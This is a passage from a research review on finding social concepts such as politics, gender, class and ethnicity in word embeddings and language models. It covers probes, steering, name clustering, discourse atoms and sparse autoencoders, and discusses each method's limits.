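Much of the 0.85 could come from recognising parties. If two parties are equal in size and don't overlap on the scale, a probe that puts every Democrat to the left of every Republican, but orders each party's members at random, would get a correlation of 0.75. The models might also have memorised the scores of well-known politicians. To check for this, the team applied the same probes, without retraining, to statements in the voice of 400 news outlets. The predictions had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. The probes therefore captured something that politicians and news outlets share.

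The team then added the probes' directions to the most predictive heads while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o, whose ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people, rated the slant of each essay. Steering strength correlated with slant at 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion. It was effective in the early and middle layers but did almost nothing when applied from the middle layers onward.

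### A chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot can also represent attributes of the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such representations in a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. They used language models to generate thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained "reading" probes on the hidden state at the end of that phrase.

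They trained a second set of probes for steering, using the hidden state at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions and generated two answers to each, steering the model to answer as if for opposite kinds of user. They counted the steering as successful if GPT-4 could tell which answer was for which user.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
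|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of steering probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Success when steering with reading probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Success when steering with steering probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

For all four attributes, the probes that read the attribute slightly less accurately steered the model better. The differences are small (117 successes out of 120, against 105), and the team seems to have chosen the strength and layers with the steering probes in mind. But *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result in four model families. When it restricted probes to the parts of the space where changes most affect later processing, their median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. Ordinary probes apparently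 rely partly on patterns that predict the label but have little influence on the output.

Some effects of steering were not obvious stereotypes. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues also showed the readings to 19 people as they chatted. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). In several cases where the probe was wrong about a person, its reading still matched how the chatbot treated them. For example, the probe classified one man as a woman, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. This is some evidence that the model was using what the probe detected,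 even when no one was steering it.

Most participants were students or researchers, and the invented conversations may exaggerate how differently people talk. A dashboard like this can also show only the attributes that its designers chose to include and were able to label. The team began with a non-binary category for gender but dropped it, partly because the classifiers confused it with sexual orientation.

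### Countries and random directions

Adding any large vector to a model's hidden states can change what it writes. In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) controlled for this by comparing country directions with random directions of the same length in a recent model, Gemma 4 31B. They computed a direction for each of four countries by taking the average hidden state over 200 sentences about the country's culture and subtracting the average over 200 Western counterparts. They then steered the model as it answered 40 prompts that named none of the countries.

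One prompt was about the nickname of "this country's" national football team. Without steering, the model named Australia's Socceroos. Steering with the four country directions produced the Super Eagles, Black Stars, Harambee Stars and Bafana Bafana, the correct nicknames for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Steering with a random direction produced England's Three Lions.

| Direction | Answers about that country | With random directions | Answers that both scoring methods accepted |
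|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 89% | 8% | 62% |
| South Africa | 79% | 8% | 55% |
| Ghana | 71% | 4% | 44% |
| Kenya | 68% | 5% | 54% |

The first two columns count an answer if either a keyword list or a Gemini model linked it to the country. The gap from random directions is large under either rule. But Said and Shock chose the best steering strength for each country using the same prompts they tested on, which inflates the results. They also didn't compare steering with telling the model which country to write about.

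Random directions probably don't correspond to anything meaningful, so the other countries are a better test of whether a direction is specific. At a moderate strength, the Ghana direction produced Ghanaian and Nigerian answers about 39% of the time each. At a higher strength, Nigerian answers fell to 15%. At the moderate strength, the direction may therefore have suggested West Africa more than Ghana.

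### What steering proves

Successful steering proves that a change along a direction is enough to alter the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining steering with a probe, since the two together make a stronger test than either alone. But even a direction that passes both tests may not be the one the model normally relies on.

Even if pushing along a direction changes a model's answer, removing that direction may leave some of the information the model uses. Suppose, as an invented example, that each hidden state has two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the model's answer depends only on *x*. In ordinary text the two numbers nearly always match, so a probe gives them equal weight and finds the direction (0.71, 0.71). Pushing along it raises both numbers, and the answer changes because of the increase in *x*. Now take an unusual text with the state (1, 0). Removing the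 probe's direction leaves (0.5, −0.5), so the model still has half of the original *x*.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) reports something similar in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress separated Republicans from Democrats with a score of 0.945, where guessing would score 0.5. When the model completed "Medicare for All would", pushing it one way along the probe's direction made it call the policy "more equitable and effective", and pushing it the other way made it call the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". When Tam removed the direction, the model's completions remained slanted. It called the policy "a step back for patient care", and on other prompts it still leaned left.

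Tam suggests that the political lean may be spread across the whole model, that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may rebuild what she removed. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, likewise warn that a single political axis can mix up different concepts. Removing one direction from word embeddings also left plenty of information about gender in them. If behaviour survives the removal of a direction, the attribute may still affect it in another way, which is consistent with the title of *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026).

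The size of the push also matters. Tam's pushes were 15% to 30% of the length of the hidden state, and Kozlowski and Boutyline's were 33%. Ordinary text may never move a model that far along one direction, so the output could depend on processing that the model rarely uses. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, pushes stronger than those they reported made the essays incoherent.

A closer test of normal use would start with two real texts that differ only in the attribute, such as requests from two users of different social classes. The researcher would run the model on the first text but set its projection on the class direction to the value from the second. If the answer changed as much as it does when the model reads the second text, the direction would account for the model's ordinary response to class. If it changed much less, the model must be getting the information some other way.

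## Can word embeddings reveal social groupings that nobody specified?

Word embeddings can reveal such groupings to some extent. When researchers had a program sort first names using only their vectors, it separated the names by gender, age and ethnicity. In one embedding it also produced a group of Israeli names, which the researchers had not thought to look for. But people still chose what to sort, how many groups to make and what to call them, and these choices strongly affected the results.

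### Sorting names without labels

In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) wanted to list an embedding's stereotypes without first choosing which groups to compare. They point out that an expert in the United States might never think to test for caste bias against people with certain Indian surnames.

The program starts with first names given to at least 1,000 Americans born between 1938 and 2017. It drops the 20% that behave least like names, which removes words such as *May* and *Virginia*. It then sorts the rest into 12 groups with k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby vectors. It also uses k-means to sort 30,000 common lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food, sports and occupations.

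Within each category, the program assigns every word to the nearest name group and picks the three words that best distinguish each group from the others. The score for a match is:

score = (average of the name group − average of all 12 groups) · (average of the three words − average of the category)

A group scores highly for *kosher* only if its names, compared with those of the other groups, are more strongly associated with that word than with food words in general.

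Because the program picks the best three words from a whole category, some scores would be high even if names and words were unrelated. To allow for this, it rotates all the name vectors together by a random amount, which preserves the distances between names but scrambles their positions relative to the words. It then picks the best three words again, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of rotations that score at least as high as the real arrangement. With 12 groups and 64 categories, there are up to 768 matches to test, so a further correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

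The program found 235 significant associations in the word2vec embedding of Google News. It found 160 in an embedding made from web pages with fastText, a relative of word2vec, and 442 in a GloVe embedding, also made from web pages. These associations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may not all be stereotypes. The test's random rotations also destroy any alignment due to word frequency, so a group of rare names might match certain words only because those words are also rare.

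### The groups it found

The table shows six of the 12 groups from Google News. Swinger and colleagues added the demographic figures afterwards, and the program did not use them.

| Typical names | Female | Average birth year | Largest racial or ethnic groups | Some matched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette, Lenna | 98% | 1968 | 84% White | *grandkids*, *knitting*, *sewing* |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn | 78% | 1993 | 95% White | *seventh grader*, *snowboarder* |
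| Miguel, Deisy, Violeta | 56% | 1986 | 70% Hispanic | *tortillas*, *pesos*, *undocumented* |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Marlon | 5% | 1984 | 59% White, 32% Black | *cornerback*, *aggravated robbery* |
| Kamal, Nailah, Kya | 65% | 1991 | 56% White, 32% Asian | *sari*, *halal*, *cricketer* |
| Yael, Moses, Michal | 40% | 1989 | 79% White | *kosher*, *shekels*, *synagogues* |

The last group, with 125 names, is the best evidence that an embedding can reveal a grouping nobody specified. The researchers say they might not have thought to define it in advance, because Israelis are a small minority in the United States. A search based on the usual racial categories would also have missed it, since most people with these names count as White.

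However, the Israeli group is not very stable. The example names for the other two embeddings include no separate Israeli group, and in GloVe *Yair* is in the same group as *Amina* and *Rani*. Even in an altered version of the Google News embedding, the group that matched *kosher* and *shekels* also matched *rubles*, *kronor* and *biathlon*, so it apparently combined Israeli names with Russian and northern European ones.

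Other groups don't correspond neatly to a category people use. The group that includes *Kamal* matched *rupees* and *sari* but also *dirhams* and *fatwa*, which suggests a mixture of South Asian and Middle Eastern names. Another group, which includes *Mia*, *Hillary* and *Penelope*, matched *socialite*, *supermodel* and *goddess*. Its demographic figures suggest no obvious label beyond "mostly women".

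In the embedding from which Bolukbasi's team had subtracted the gender direction, names still formed groups ranging from 5% to 99% female, in line with Gonen and Goldberg's result for other words. The subtraction had some effect, since the two most male groups had no significant associations left. But the most female group was still associated with *registered nurse*, and a group whose names were 49% Black with *aggravated robbery*. An open-ended search can therefore find stereotypes that remain after a correction aimed at one category.

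### What people supplied

The list of names largely determined which groupings could appear. No Asian American group emerged from first names, even when the researchers asked for many more groups. When they used surnames from the 2010 census instead, one group was largely Asian and included *Yu*, *Tamashiro*, *Heng* and *Nakamura*. They suggest that Asian American naming practices may explain the difference.

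Surnames also separated groups by national origin. One group, with *Gauthier* and *Lafrance*, matched *maple syrup*, *separatist* and *loonie*, the Canadian dollar coin. But surnames cannot separate men from women or the young from the old. A grouping that doesn't affect names, such as sexual orientation, cannot appear on either list.

Counting each name once, whether rare or common, also made smaller ethnic groups easier to see. When the team instead sampled names according to how many people have them, the groups mostly split by gender and age, and one group could consist entirely of people called Michael.

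The researchers also chose the number of groups. K-means produces 12 groups if the number is set to 12, whether or not the names naturally fall into that many. A few groups were enough to show some demographic differences, and using more groups showed finer distinctions.

### Can a crowd confirm a discovery?

To check whether the associations reflected real stereotypes, Swinger and colleagues asked crowd workers in the United States to match sets of three words to groups of names. When shown *registered nurse*, *homemaker* and *chairwoman* with eight name groups, for example, workers most often chose the group with *Janice* and *Jeanette*, which was also the program's match. Workers had an average of 8.1 groups to choose from, so guessing would be right about one time in eight. Their most common choice was the same as the program's 65% of the time.

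| Embedding | Significant associations | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 235 | 72% |
| fastText, web pages | 160 | 80% |
| GloVe, web pages | 442 | 48% |

The workers saw only the 12 highest-scoring categories for each embedding, or roughly 290 of the 837 associations, so agreement on the rest might be lower. Many people in pilot tests did not recognise the names, so the team required workers to sort 36 names into the 12 groups and get more than half right, which only 37% did. Agreement among people who already recognise the groups is weak evidence that the public would agree.

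The larger problem is that this test can confirm only stereotypes people already know. The researchers asked workers about society's stereotypes, not their personal beliefs, and paid a bonus for agreeing with most other workers. This was a sensible way to avoid leading questions, since people can usually invent a reason to link any word with any group. But if the program had found a real association in the news that no worker had noticed, the workers would have chosen a different group, and the test would have counted the discovery as an error.

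Some of GloVe's many unconfirmed associations could therefore be noise, and others could be real patterns that the workers didn't know about. For example, American workers probably couldn't confirm caste bias, which is the kind of bias the researchers gave as a reason for their method. Reading the source articles, or asking people who know the groups well, would better test an unfamiliar association.

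### Finding a community's own stereotypes

Another approach is to name two groups and let a program find what a community associates with each. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, trained word2vec on 2.8 million comments from The Red Pill, a Reddit forum whose members believe that society oppresses men. They ranked adjectives by how much closer each was to words for women than to words for men, clustered the highest-ranking ones, and labelled each cluster using an existing dictionary of semantic categories.

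WEATs with standard word lists would have missed most of the gender associations found on this forum. The test linking men with career and women with family gave a significant result (p = 0.013), but those for science and mathematics (p = 0.411) and the arts (p = 0.366) did not. The ranking associated women with *casual*, *flirtatious* and other words about sex and appearance, and men with *visionary* and *tactician*. "Power, organizing" was the most common label for the men's clusters and the 61st most common for the women's.

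In the Google News embeddings, the method reproduced the stereotypes that earlier WEATs had found, but some were not prominent. Out of several hundred clusters, only five concerned the arts and one concerned science and mathematics. Clothing was among the most common labels for women, and warfare and sports were among the most common for men. The earlier tests therefore gave little idea of how much science and the arts contribute to the overall gender pattern.

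The fixed labels can also hide a discovery. The team compared the words associated with Islam and Christianity on an atheist forum. One of the main labels for Christianity was "Anatomy and physiology", because the cluster included *biological*, *evolutionary* and *genetic*. Atheists were probably arguing with Christians about evolution, but the dictionary lists those words under a heading about bodies. Slang is even harder to label. When none of a cluster's words were in the dictionary, the program copied the label of the nearest cluster.

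In *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) revised the method to favour words that are both common and strongly associated with a group. This should help with words like *gurian*, which ranked among the most masculine adjectives on The Red Pill although it appeared only 16 times. The new version also sets the number of clusters automatically. Researchers still have to name the two groups, so both versions can find associations that nobody specified but not new groups.

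### Screening more categories

Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, found that earlier searches for bias had been narrow. Of 28 papers on bias in word embeddings, 26 mentioned gender and 15 mentioned race or ethnicity. About a tenth mentioned subjects such as age or religion, and none mentioned political views.

Rozado built directions for all of these categories, as well as for class, looks and sexual orientation, in seven popular embeddings, then projected onto them 3,623 words that an existing dictionary marks as positive or negative. Negative words leaned toward older people, plain looks, the working and middle classes, Muslims, conservatives, and names common among African Americans. Positive words leaned feminine in most of the embeddings. The results were similar with 16 other dictionaries, with an average correlation of 0.84.

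These leanings have several possible explanations. People generally want to be rich, so words about wealth may be positive without implying contempt for workers. Rozado also notes that the dictionaries mark both *sufferer* and *uncompassionate* as negative, even though *sufferer* invites sympathy rather than blame.

To see which traits were involved, Rozado compared the political direction with 3,872 pairs of opposites from WordNet, a large lexical database. The conservative end aligned with words such as *intolerant* and *stingy*, and the liberal end with *broad-minded* and *generous*. This search is more open because Rozado did not choose the traits one by one. But *liberal* can also mean generous or broad-minded, and those senses may explain part of the result.

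Rozado suggests that researchers neglected some categories partly because most academics are liberal, but concedes that this does not explain why they also overlooked religious minorities. Gender may also have attracted so much attention because embeddings capture it unusually well. Rozado chose every social category in the study, so it still found concepts that someone had specified, though less directly. But it does show that the earlier focus on gender and race reflected what researchers had looked for as well as what the embeddings contained.

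### Topics in reports of violent deaths

A search can also start without any groups at all. Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths*, trained word2vec on 568,262 short accounts of suicides, homicides and other violent deaths in the United States. They then looked for a set of vectors, called discourse atoms, that could be combined to rebuild the vector of every word:

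word ≈ c₁ × atom₁ + c₂ × atom₂ + … + c₅ × atom₅

Each word can use at most five atoms, in amounts given by the numbers *c*. In *Talk of Family*, Hardie, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues (2024) give the example of *ring*, which might combine separate atoms for jewellery, sports and sounds. The program alternates between finding the best amounts for the current atoms and adjusting the atoms to reduce the remaining error. Sparse autoencoders apply a similar idea to hidden states.

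The team tried between 15 and 2,000 atoms and settled on 225, which accounted for 63% of the variation in the word vectors. They labeled each atom after reading the 25 terms closest to it.

Many of the topics had no counterpart in the official coding of the deaths. One, "preparation for death", included *prepaid_funeral* and *giving_away*. Another, "everything seemed fine", included *ate_breakfast* and *watched_television*. The closest to a new social grouping was a topic with *recluse*, *heavy_drinker*, *very_ill* and *bedridden*. It describes a recognisable kind of person who is isolated, ill and often dependent on alcohol. This seems to be a concept that nobody specified in advance, at least in how officials write about the dead.

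For the gender results, the team specified a direction using words such as *woman* and *man*. Topics that leaned feminine tended to be more common in accounts of female victims, with a correlation of 0.69. The most feminine topic was sedatives and pain medication, and the most masculine was the military. The team was surprised that a topic about games was the seventh most masculine, and mentioned a possible link to deadly games such as Russian roulette. But the terms closest to that topic include *volleyball*, *dominoes* and *chess*, so the topic may mostly reflect what men were doing before they died.

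People who label topics by hand can also see social concepts that aren't there. In a preprint of the same study, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues (2021) list the ten closest terms for every topic. The topic they call "Employer-related" includes *excellent_employee*, *illegal_immigrant*, *abandoned_warehouse* and *avid_hunter*. All ten of its terms begin with a vowel, as do all ten in "Problematic arrest", "Observations" and "Illegals". The program probably grouped these terms because they follow the word *an*. Similarly, "Family and domestic" includes *families* and *wives* but also *chests*, *mouths* and *patrol_cars*, all of which could follow *their*.

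The researchers labelled more than a dozen other topics as grammatical, so they knew about the problem. But a list with a few social words is easy to mistake for a social category. Checking which words most often appear just before the listed terms would expose many of these mistakes.

Hardie and colleagues used the same method on 1,396 interviews with American adults. Two of the researchers labelled the topics independently and settled disagreements by discussion. This guards against one person's odd reading, but the same word list could still mislead both of them. The team then chose three of the 75 topics to measure how much people talked about family, and found that people without a college degree talked about it more. The topics came from the interviews, but the researchers had decided to study family and social class before they began.

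## Can automatic methods find unspecified social concepts in language models?

Automatic methods can find some social concepts that nobody specified. The clearest results come from news headlines and speeches in the US Congress, in which a tool called a sparse autoencoder found themes such as a woman's personal journey and tax breaks for the wealthy. There is less evidence that these methods can find categories such as race, class and caste. The concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its size, settings and the texts it learns from.

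### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder turns a vector *x* from a language model into a long list of activations, *z*, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x*. Each item on the list is a feature with its own direction, *d*, and the rebuilt vector, *x̂*, is the sum of the active features' directions (plus a constant, left out here):

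x̂ = z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + … + z_M × d_M

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this quantity as small as possible over many texts:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes activations toward zero, and λ sets its strength. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations. In both versions, the researcher chooses the length of the list and how sparse the activations should be, but not the concepts.

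The method resembles the discourse atoms that Arseniev-Koehler's team fitted to word vectors. It assumes that a large collection of texts involves thousands of concepts but that any one sentence involves only a few. There can therefore be more features than the vector has dimensions.

The penalty can lead the network to combine two ideas that often occur together, even if the language model represents them separately. As an invented example, suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "woman" and (0, 1) for "nurse", and a text about a female nurse has the vector (1, 1). Two features along those directions rebuild it with activations of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds it with one activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. If female nurses are common in the texts, the network may therefore learn the combined feature.

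### How a second model names the features

At first, researchers know a feature only by the texts that activate it. There are usually too many features for people to label, so researchers use a language model to name them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten texts that activated a feature strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and asked for a concept present in the first ten and absent from the second. They repeated this to get three candidate names. They then used a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, to label which of 200 texts fitted each name, and kept the name whose labels best matched the feature's activations.

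A later extension of the method, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), compares the texts that activate a feature most strongly with texts that do not activate it. The choice of comparison texts probably affects how specific the feature names are. A feature for stories about live-in maids might be named "housework" if the stories were compared with random texts, but if they were compared with stories about office cleaners, the name would have to mention that the maids live in their employers' homes.

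The features are mixed. Those from headlines include "economic inequality" and "protests or actions of dissent". Those from Congress include tax cuts for the wealthy, but also people named Katie or Kathryn.

### Better at listing concepts than detecting them

Sparse autoencoders have done badly at finding concepts that researchers specify. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did not outperform those that used the model's hidden states directly, even when the examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

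Wu and colleagues got a similar result with 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the hidden states and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than autoencoder features did. Telling a model to write about a concept also worked better than steering it with an autoencoder feature.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these tests measured the wrong skill. Rebuilding a hidden state loses some information, so a classifier that uses the original state should have an advantage when a researcher already has a concept and labelled examples. But the simpler methods are poorly suited to listing concepts that nobody thought to label.

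In the main example from inside a running language model, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, and further experiments confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. It would have been hard to guess in advance which concepts to test for.

Peng and colleagues define an "unknown" concept as one that the researcher could not have named beforehand as the answer to the question. The concept itself may be familiar. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks on headlines. Most of their unknown concepts therefore already have names but are unspecified when the search begins.

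The division between known and unknown concepts fits the results they review, but they chose it after seeing those results. They also acknowledge newer work in which autoencoders do well with known concepts. The other main success they cite is the study of headlines and speeches, which several of them wrote.

### What predicted clicks and party

Movva and colleagues used experiments from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed visitors one of two headlines for the same article. They trained an autoencoder on embeddings of about 8,800 examples and used a regression to pick the 20 features that best predicted which headline got more clicks. They named these features, then had GPT-4o-mini check 4,400 new examples for each named concept instead of relying on the activations. Fifteen of the 20 concepts were statistically significant in a regression that included all of them. The table shows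 nine of these, with the difference in average outcome between headlines with and without the concept.

| Concept in the headline | Difference |
|---|---|
| Photographs or other images | +0.26 |
| Discomfort or embarrassment | +0.16 |
| Being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 |
| A woman and her personal journey | +0.14 |
| A male protagonist | +0.11 |
| Politicians or politics | −0.10 |
| A question to the reader | −0.12 |
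| Collective human responsibility | −0.13 |
| Actions that help a community | −0.16 |

Two of these concepts involve gender, which nobody had asked about. But stories about women and stories about men both attracted clicks, so readers may simply prefer stories about a single person.

The team also used the procedure to predict speakers' parties from speeches in the 2005–07 Congress and ratings from Yelp restaurant reviews. Discussing illegal immigration predicted that a speaker was a Republican, while criticising tax breaks for the wealthy predicted a Democrat. Across the three datasets, 45 of 60 concepts were significant, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. The Congress run took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

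Most of the concepts predict very little on their own. Individual headline concepts scored between 0.51 and 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. All 20 together scored 0.69 for headlines and 0.70 for Congress.

The team checked whether the results were new by comparing them with earlier studies of the same texts. Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues had listed 300 two- and three-word phrases that distinguish Republicans from Democrats in Congress. Counts of those phrases scored 0.61. Adding the 33 significant concepts from a larger run of 100 raised the score to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 still predicted party after controlling for the phrases. For headlines, an earlier study had produced five concepts, which scored 0.59. Adding the 15 new ones raised the score to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

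Many of the new findings are more precise versions of old ones. The phrase list had linked "oil companies" with Democrats, and the autoencoder showed that the relevant speeches criticise oil companies. Earlier work had found that negative words increase clicks, and the new results point to embarrassment and offensive behaviour in particular. One concept, criticism of how the government divides resources between needs at home and actions abroad, would be hard to capture with any short phrase. These findings add to the earlier work, but political scientists would recognise all of them.

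The researchers also had to choose an outcome, in this case the speaker's party. The autoencoder found its features without using party, but the researchers then kept only the features that predicted it. A way of talking about the poor that was equally common among Democrats and Republicans would have been dropped, however important it was in American politics.

An outcome can also be correlated with another variable. If Democrats mostly represented cities, for example, a feature about subways would predict party without revealing anything about ideology. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* controls for other variables when selecting features, but researchers have to name those variables themselves. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends using statistics designed for testing many features at once.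 Otherwise, if 1,000 irrelevant features were each tested at the usual 5% level, about 50 would look significant by chance.

### Gender, race, class and caste

Peng and colleagues mainly treat stereotypes as a topic for future work. The problems they list as suitable include how language models stereotype demographic groups and which features automated hiring tools rely on. An audit could change the demographic details in a prompt and use an autoencoder to list what changes in the answers. The researcher would still choose the groups, as in Ferrer's work on Reddit, but would not have to specify the stereotypes.

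A study by Movva and colleagues suggests that such an audit could find things people were not looking for. They used autoencoders to find which kinds of chatbot answers people had preferred in data collected to train models. People often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

Tumurchuluun's team applied sparse autoencoders to stereotypes in four languages, but chose the categories, such as age and disability, in advance. Finding a social division that nobody specified, as clustering did with Israeli first names, is a harder test. It also requires the autoencoder to learn that division as a feature.

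### Unstable and missing features

Two autoencoders trained on the same data, with different random starting values, can learn different features. If the features were simply the model's own concepts, they should not depend on those starting values. A researcher who found a feature for some unfamiliar social type could not assume that a second run would find it too.

Features can also split or absorb one another. A small autoencoder might have one feature for pets, while a larger one has separate features for dogs and cats but none for pets in general. In absorption, the general feature remains but stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. A feature for women might stop responding to texts about nurses because a "female nurse" feature already includes that information. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model does not associate nurses with women.

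Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that many of these problems come from autoencoders that are too small or too sparse. They assume that each vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, and that a text's features can be worked out from its vector. They then prove that an autoencoder with room for *m* features will recover a concept if:

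frequency of the concept ≥ C × combined frequency of all concepts outside the *m* most common

Here C is an unspecified constant in the theorem. The right-hand side shrinks as *m* grows, so larger autoencoders recover rarer concepts while keeping the common ones. The proof also requires a suitable sparsity setting and texts in which concepts sometimes appear separately.

The theory predicts that a general feature can disappear in medium-sized autoencoders and return in larger ones. The team tested this with features for the first letters of words. The table shows how often the best feature for "begins with *a*" responded to items with each of four beginnings.

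| Size of autoencoder | *ah* | *ab* | *ap* | *as* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 features | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 features | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 features | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate features for *ab*, *ap* and *as* covered most of the cases instead. The dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active features per text as the largest ones, so too much sparsity may have been the main cause.

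They also compared autoencoders of different sizes, trained on embeddings of 90 million texts from two recent models. About 70% of the features in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a close match in each of five larger ones. When the training texts differed, between 26% and 59% of features matched. For principal components, at most 15% matched.

These results weaken the claim that the features are arbitrary, but many features still have no match. Agreement between the two models was much lower. Of about 131,000 features in each model's largest autoencoder, roughly 11,000 (8%) matched, or about 21% under a looser standard. A sociologist could reasonably train several autoencoders and trust only the features that recur, though this would favour common concepts.

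Rare concepts are a problem for the study of minorities. If the theory is right, gender should appear early because so many texts involve it, while caste might appear only in a very large autoencoder trained on English web pages. Training on texts that often mention caste, such as Indian matrimonial advertisements, should help. Movva's autoencoders needed only about a thousand features because each was trained on one kind of text.

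A larger autoencoder cannot separate concepts that always occur together. If every nurse in the texts were a woman, there would be no evidence for treating "nurse" and "woman" as two features. Race and class overlap less, but in some collections of texts they may overlap enough to merge into one feature.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also suggest why a model's features might match human concepts. Someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save effort by using one word for "sidewalk-tree", but that word wouldn't work for a tree standing alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work in more situations, so any system that describes many situations in few words tends toward the same basic concepts. They point to the Swadesh list, a set of concepts such as "knee", "river" and "red" that nearly all languages have words for.

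This is the most direct argument that a model's concepts should match human ones in general, not only the ones researchers look for. It is weaker for social concepts, because societies agree much more about things like knees and rivers than about castes and classes. The team's tests of general and specific concepts used spelling, cities and biological species, none of which is a social category. Language models also learn from human writing, so they could pick up human concepts from it without any pressure to be economical.

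### Names limited to existing words

Automatic names have another limit, because the naming model has to describe every feature in ordinary language. Movva and colleagues prove a rule for how much a poor name can matter. Call the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a feature its gap. Then:

gap for the name ≥ gap for the feature − δ

For rare concepts, δ is roughly 1 minus the lower of two shares: the share of texts activating the feature that fit its name, and the share of texts fitting the name that activate the feature. If a feature's gap is 0.16 and both shares are 0.9, δ is about 0.1, so the named concept must have a gap of at least about 0.06. If the lower share is 0.8, δ is about 0.2, which is larger than the feature's gap, so the rule does not guarantee any gap for the named concept, though the name may still predict the outcome.

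Peng and colleagues answer concerns about unreliable features by noting that researchers can test a named concept without the autoencoder. If a name fits badly, the concept will probably fail to predict the outcome in new texts. This protects well against false discoveries, but it also removes real patterns that are hard to name. A feature that no existing phrase fits would get the best of three poor names and then probably fail the test. Fifteen of Movva's 60 concepts failed, and the published test does not show whether they were noise, overlapped with other concepts or had bad names. Coining a new word might help a badly named feature pass the test.

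GPT-4o proposed the names and GPT-4o-mini applied them, so the checks could also miss a mistake that both models tend to make. For example, if both treated regional slang as a sign of poverty, a feature for dialect could be mistaken for a feature for class. Human readers from the region would be a better check.

### How laboratories now regard the approach

The leading laboratories have become less interested in using sparse autoencoders to explain whole models. According to *Position*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after the disappointing results on known concepts. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others, December 2025) describes a wider move from reverse-engineering models to solving particular safety problems. But a project write-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called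 sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool".

Some researchers now doubt that a separate dictionary of features is necessary, and instead study a model's own neurons, the individual units it computes with. Researchers had turned to autoencoders largely because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that the field misread this evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons have functions people can describe concisely.

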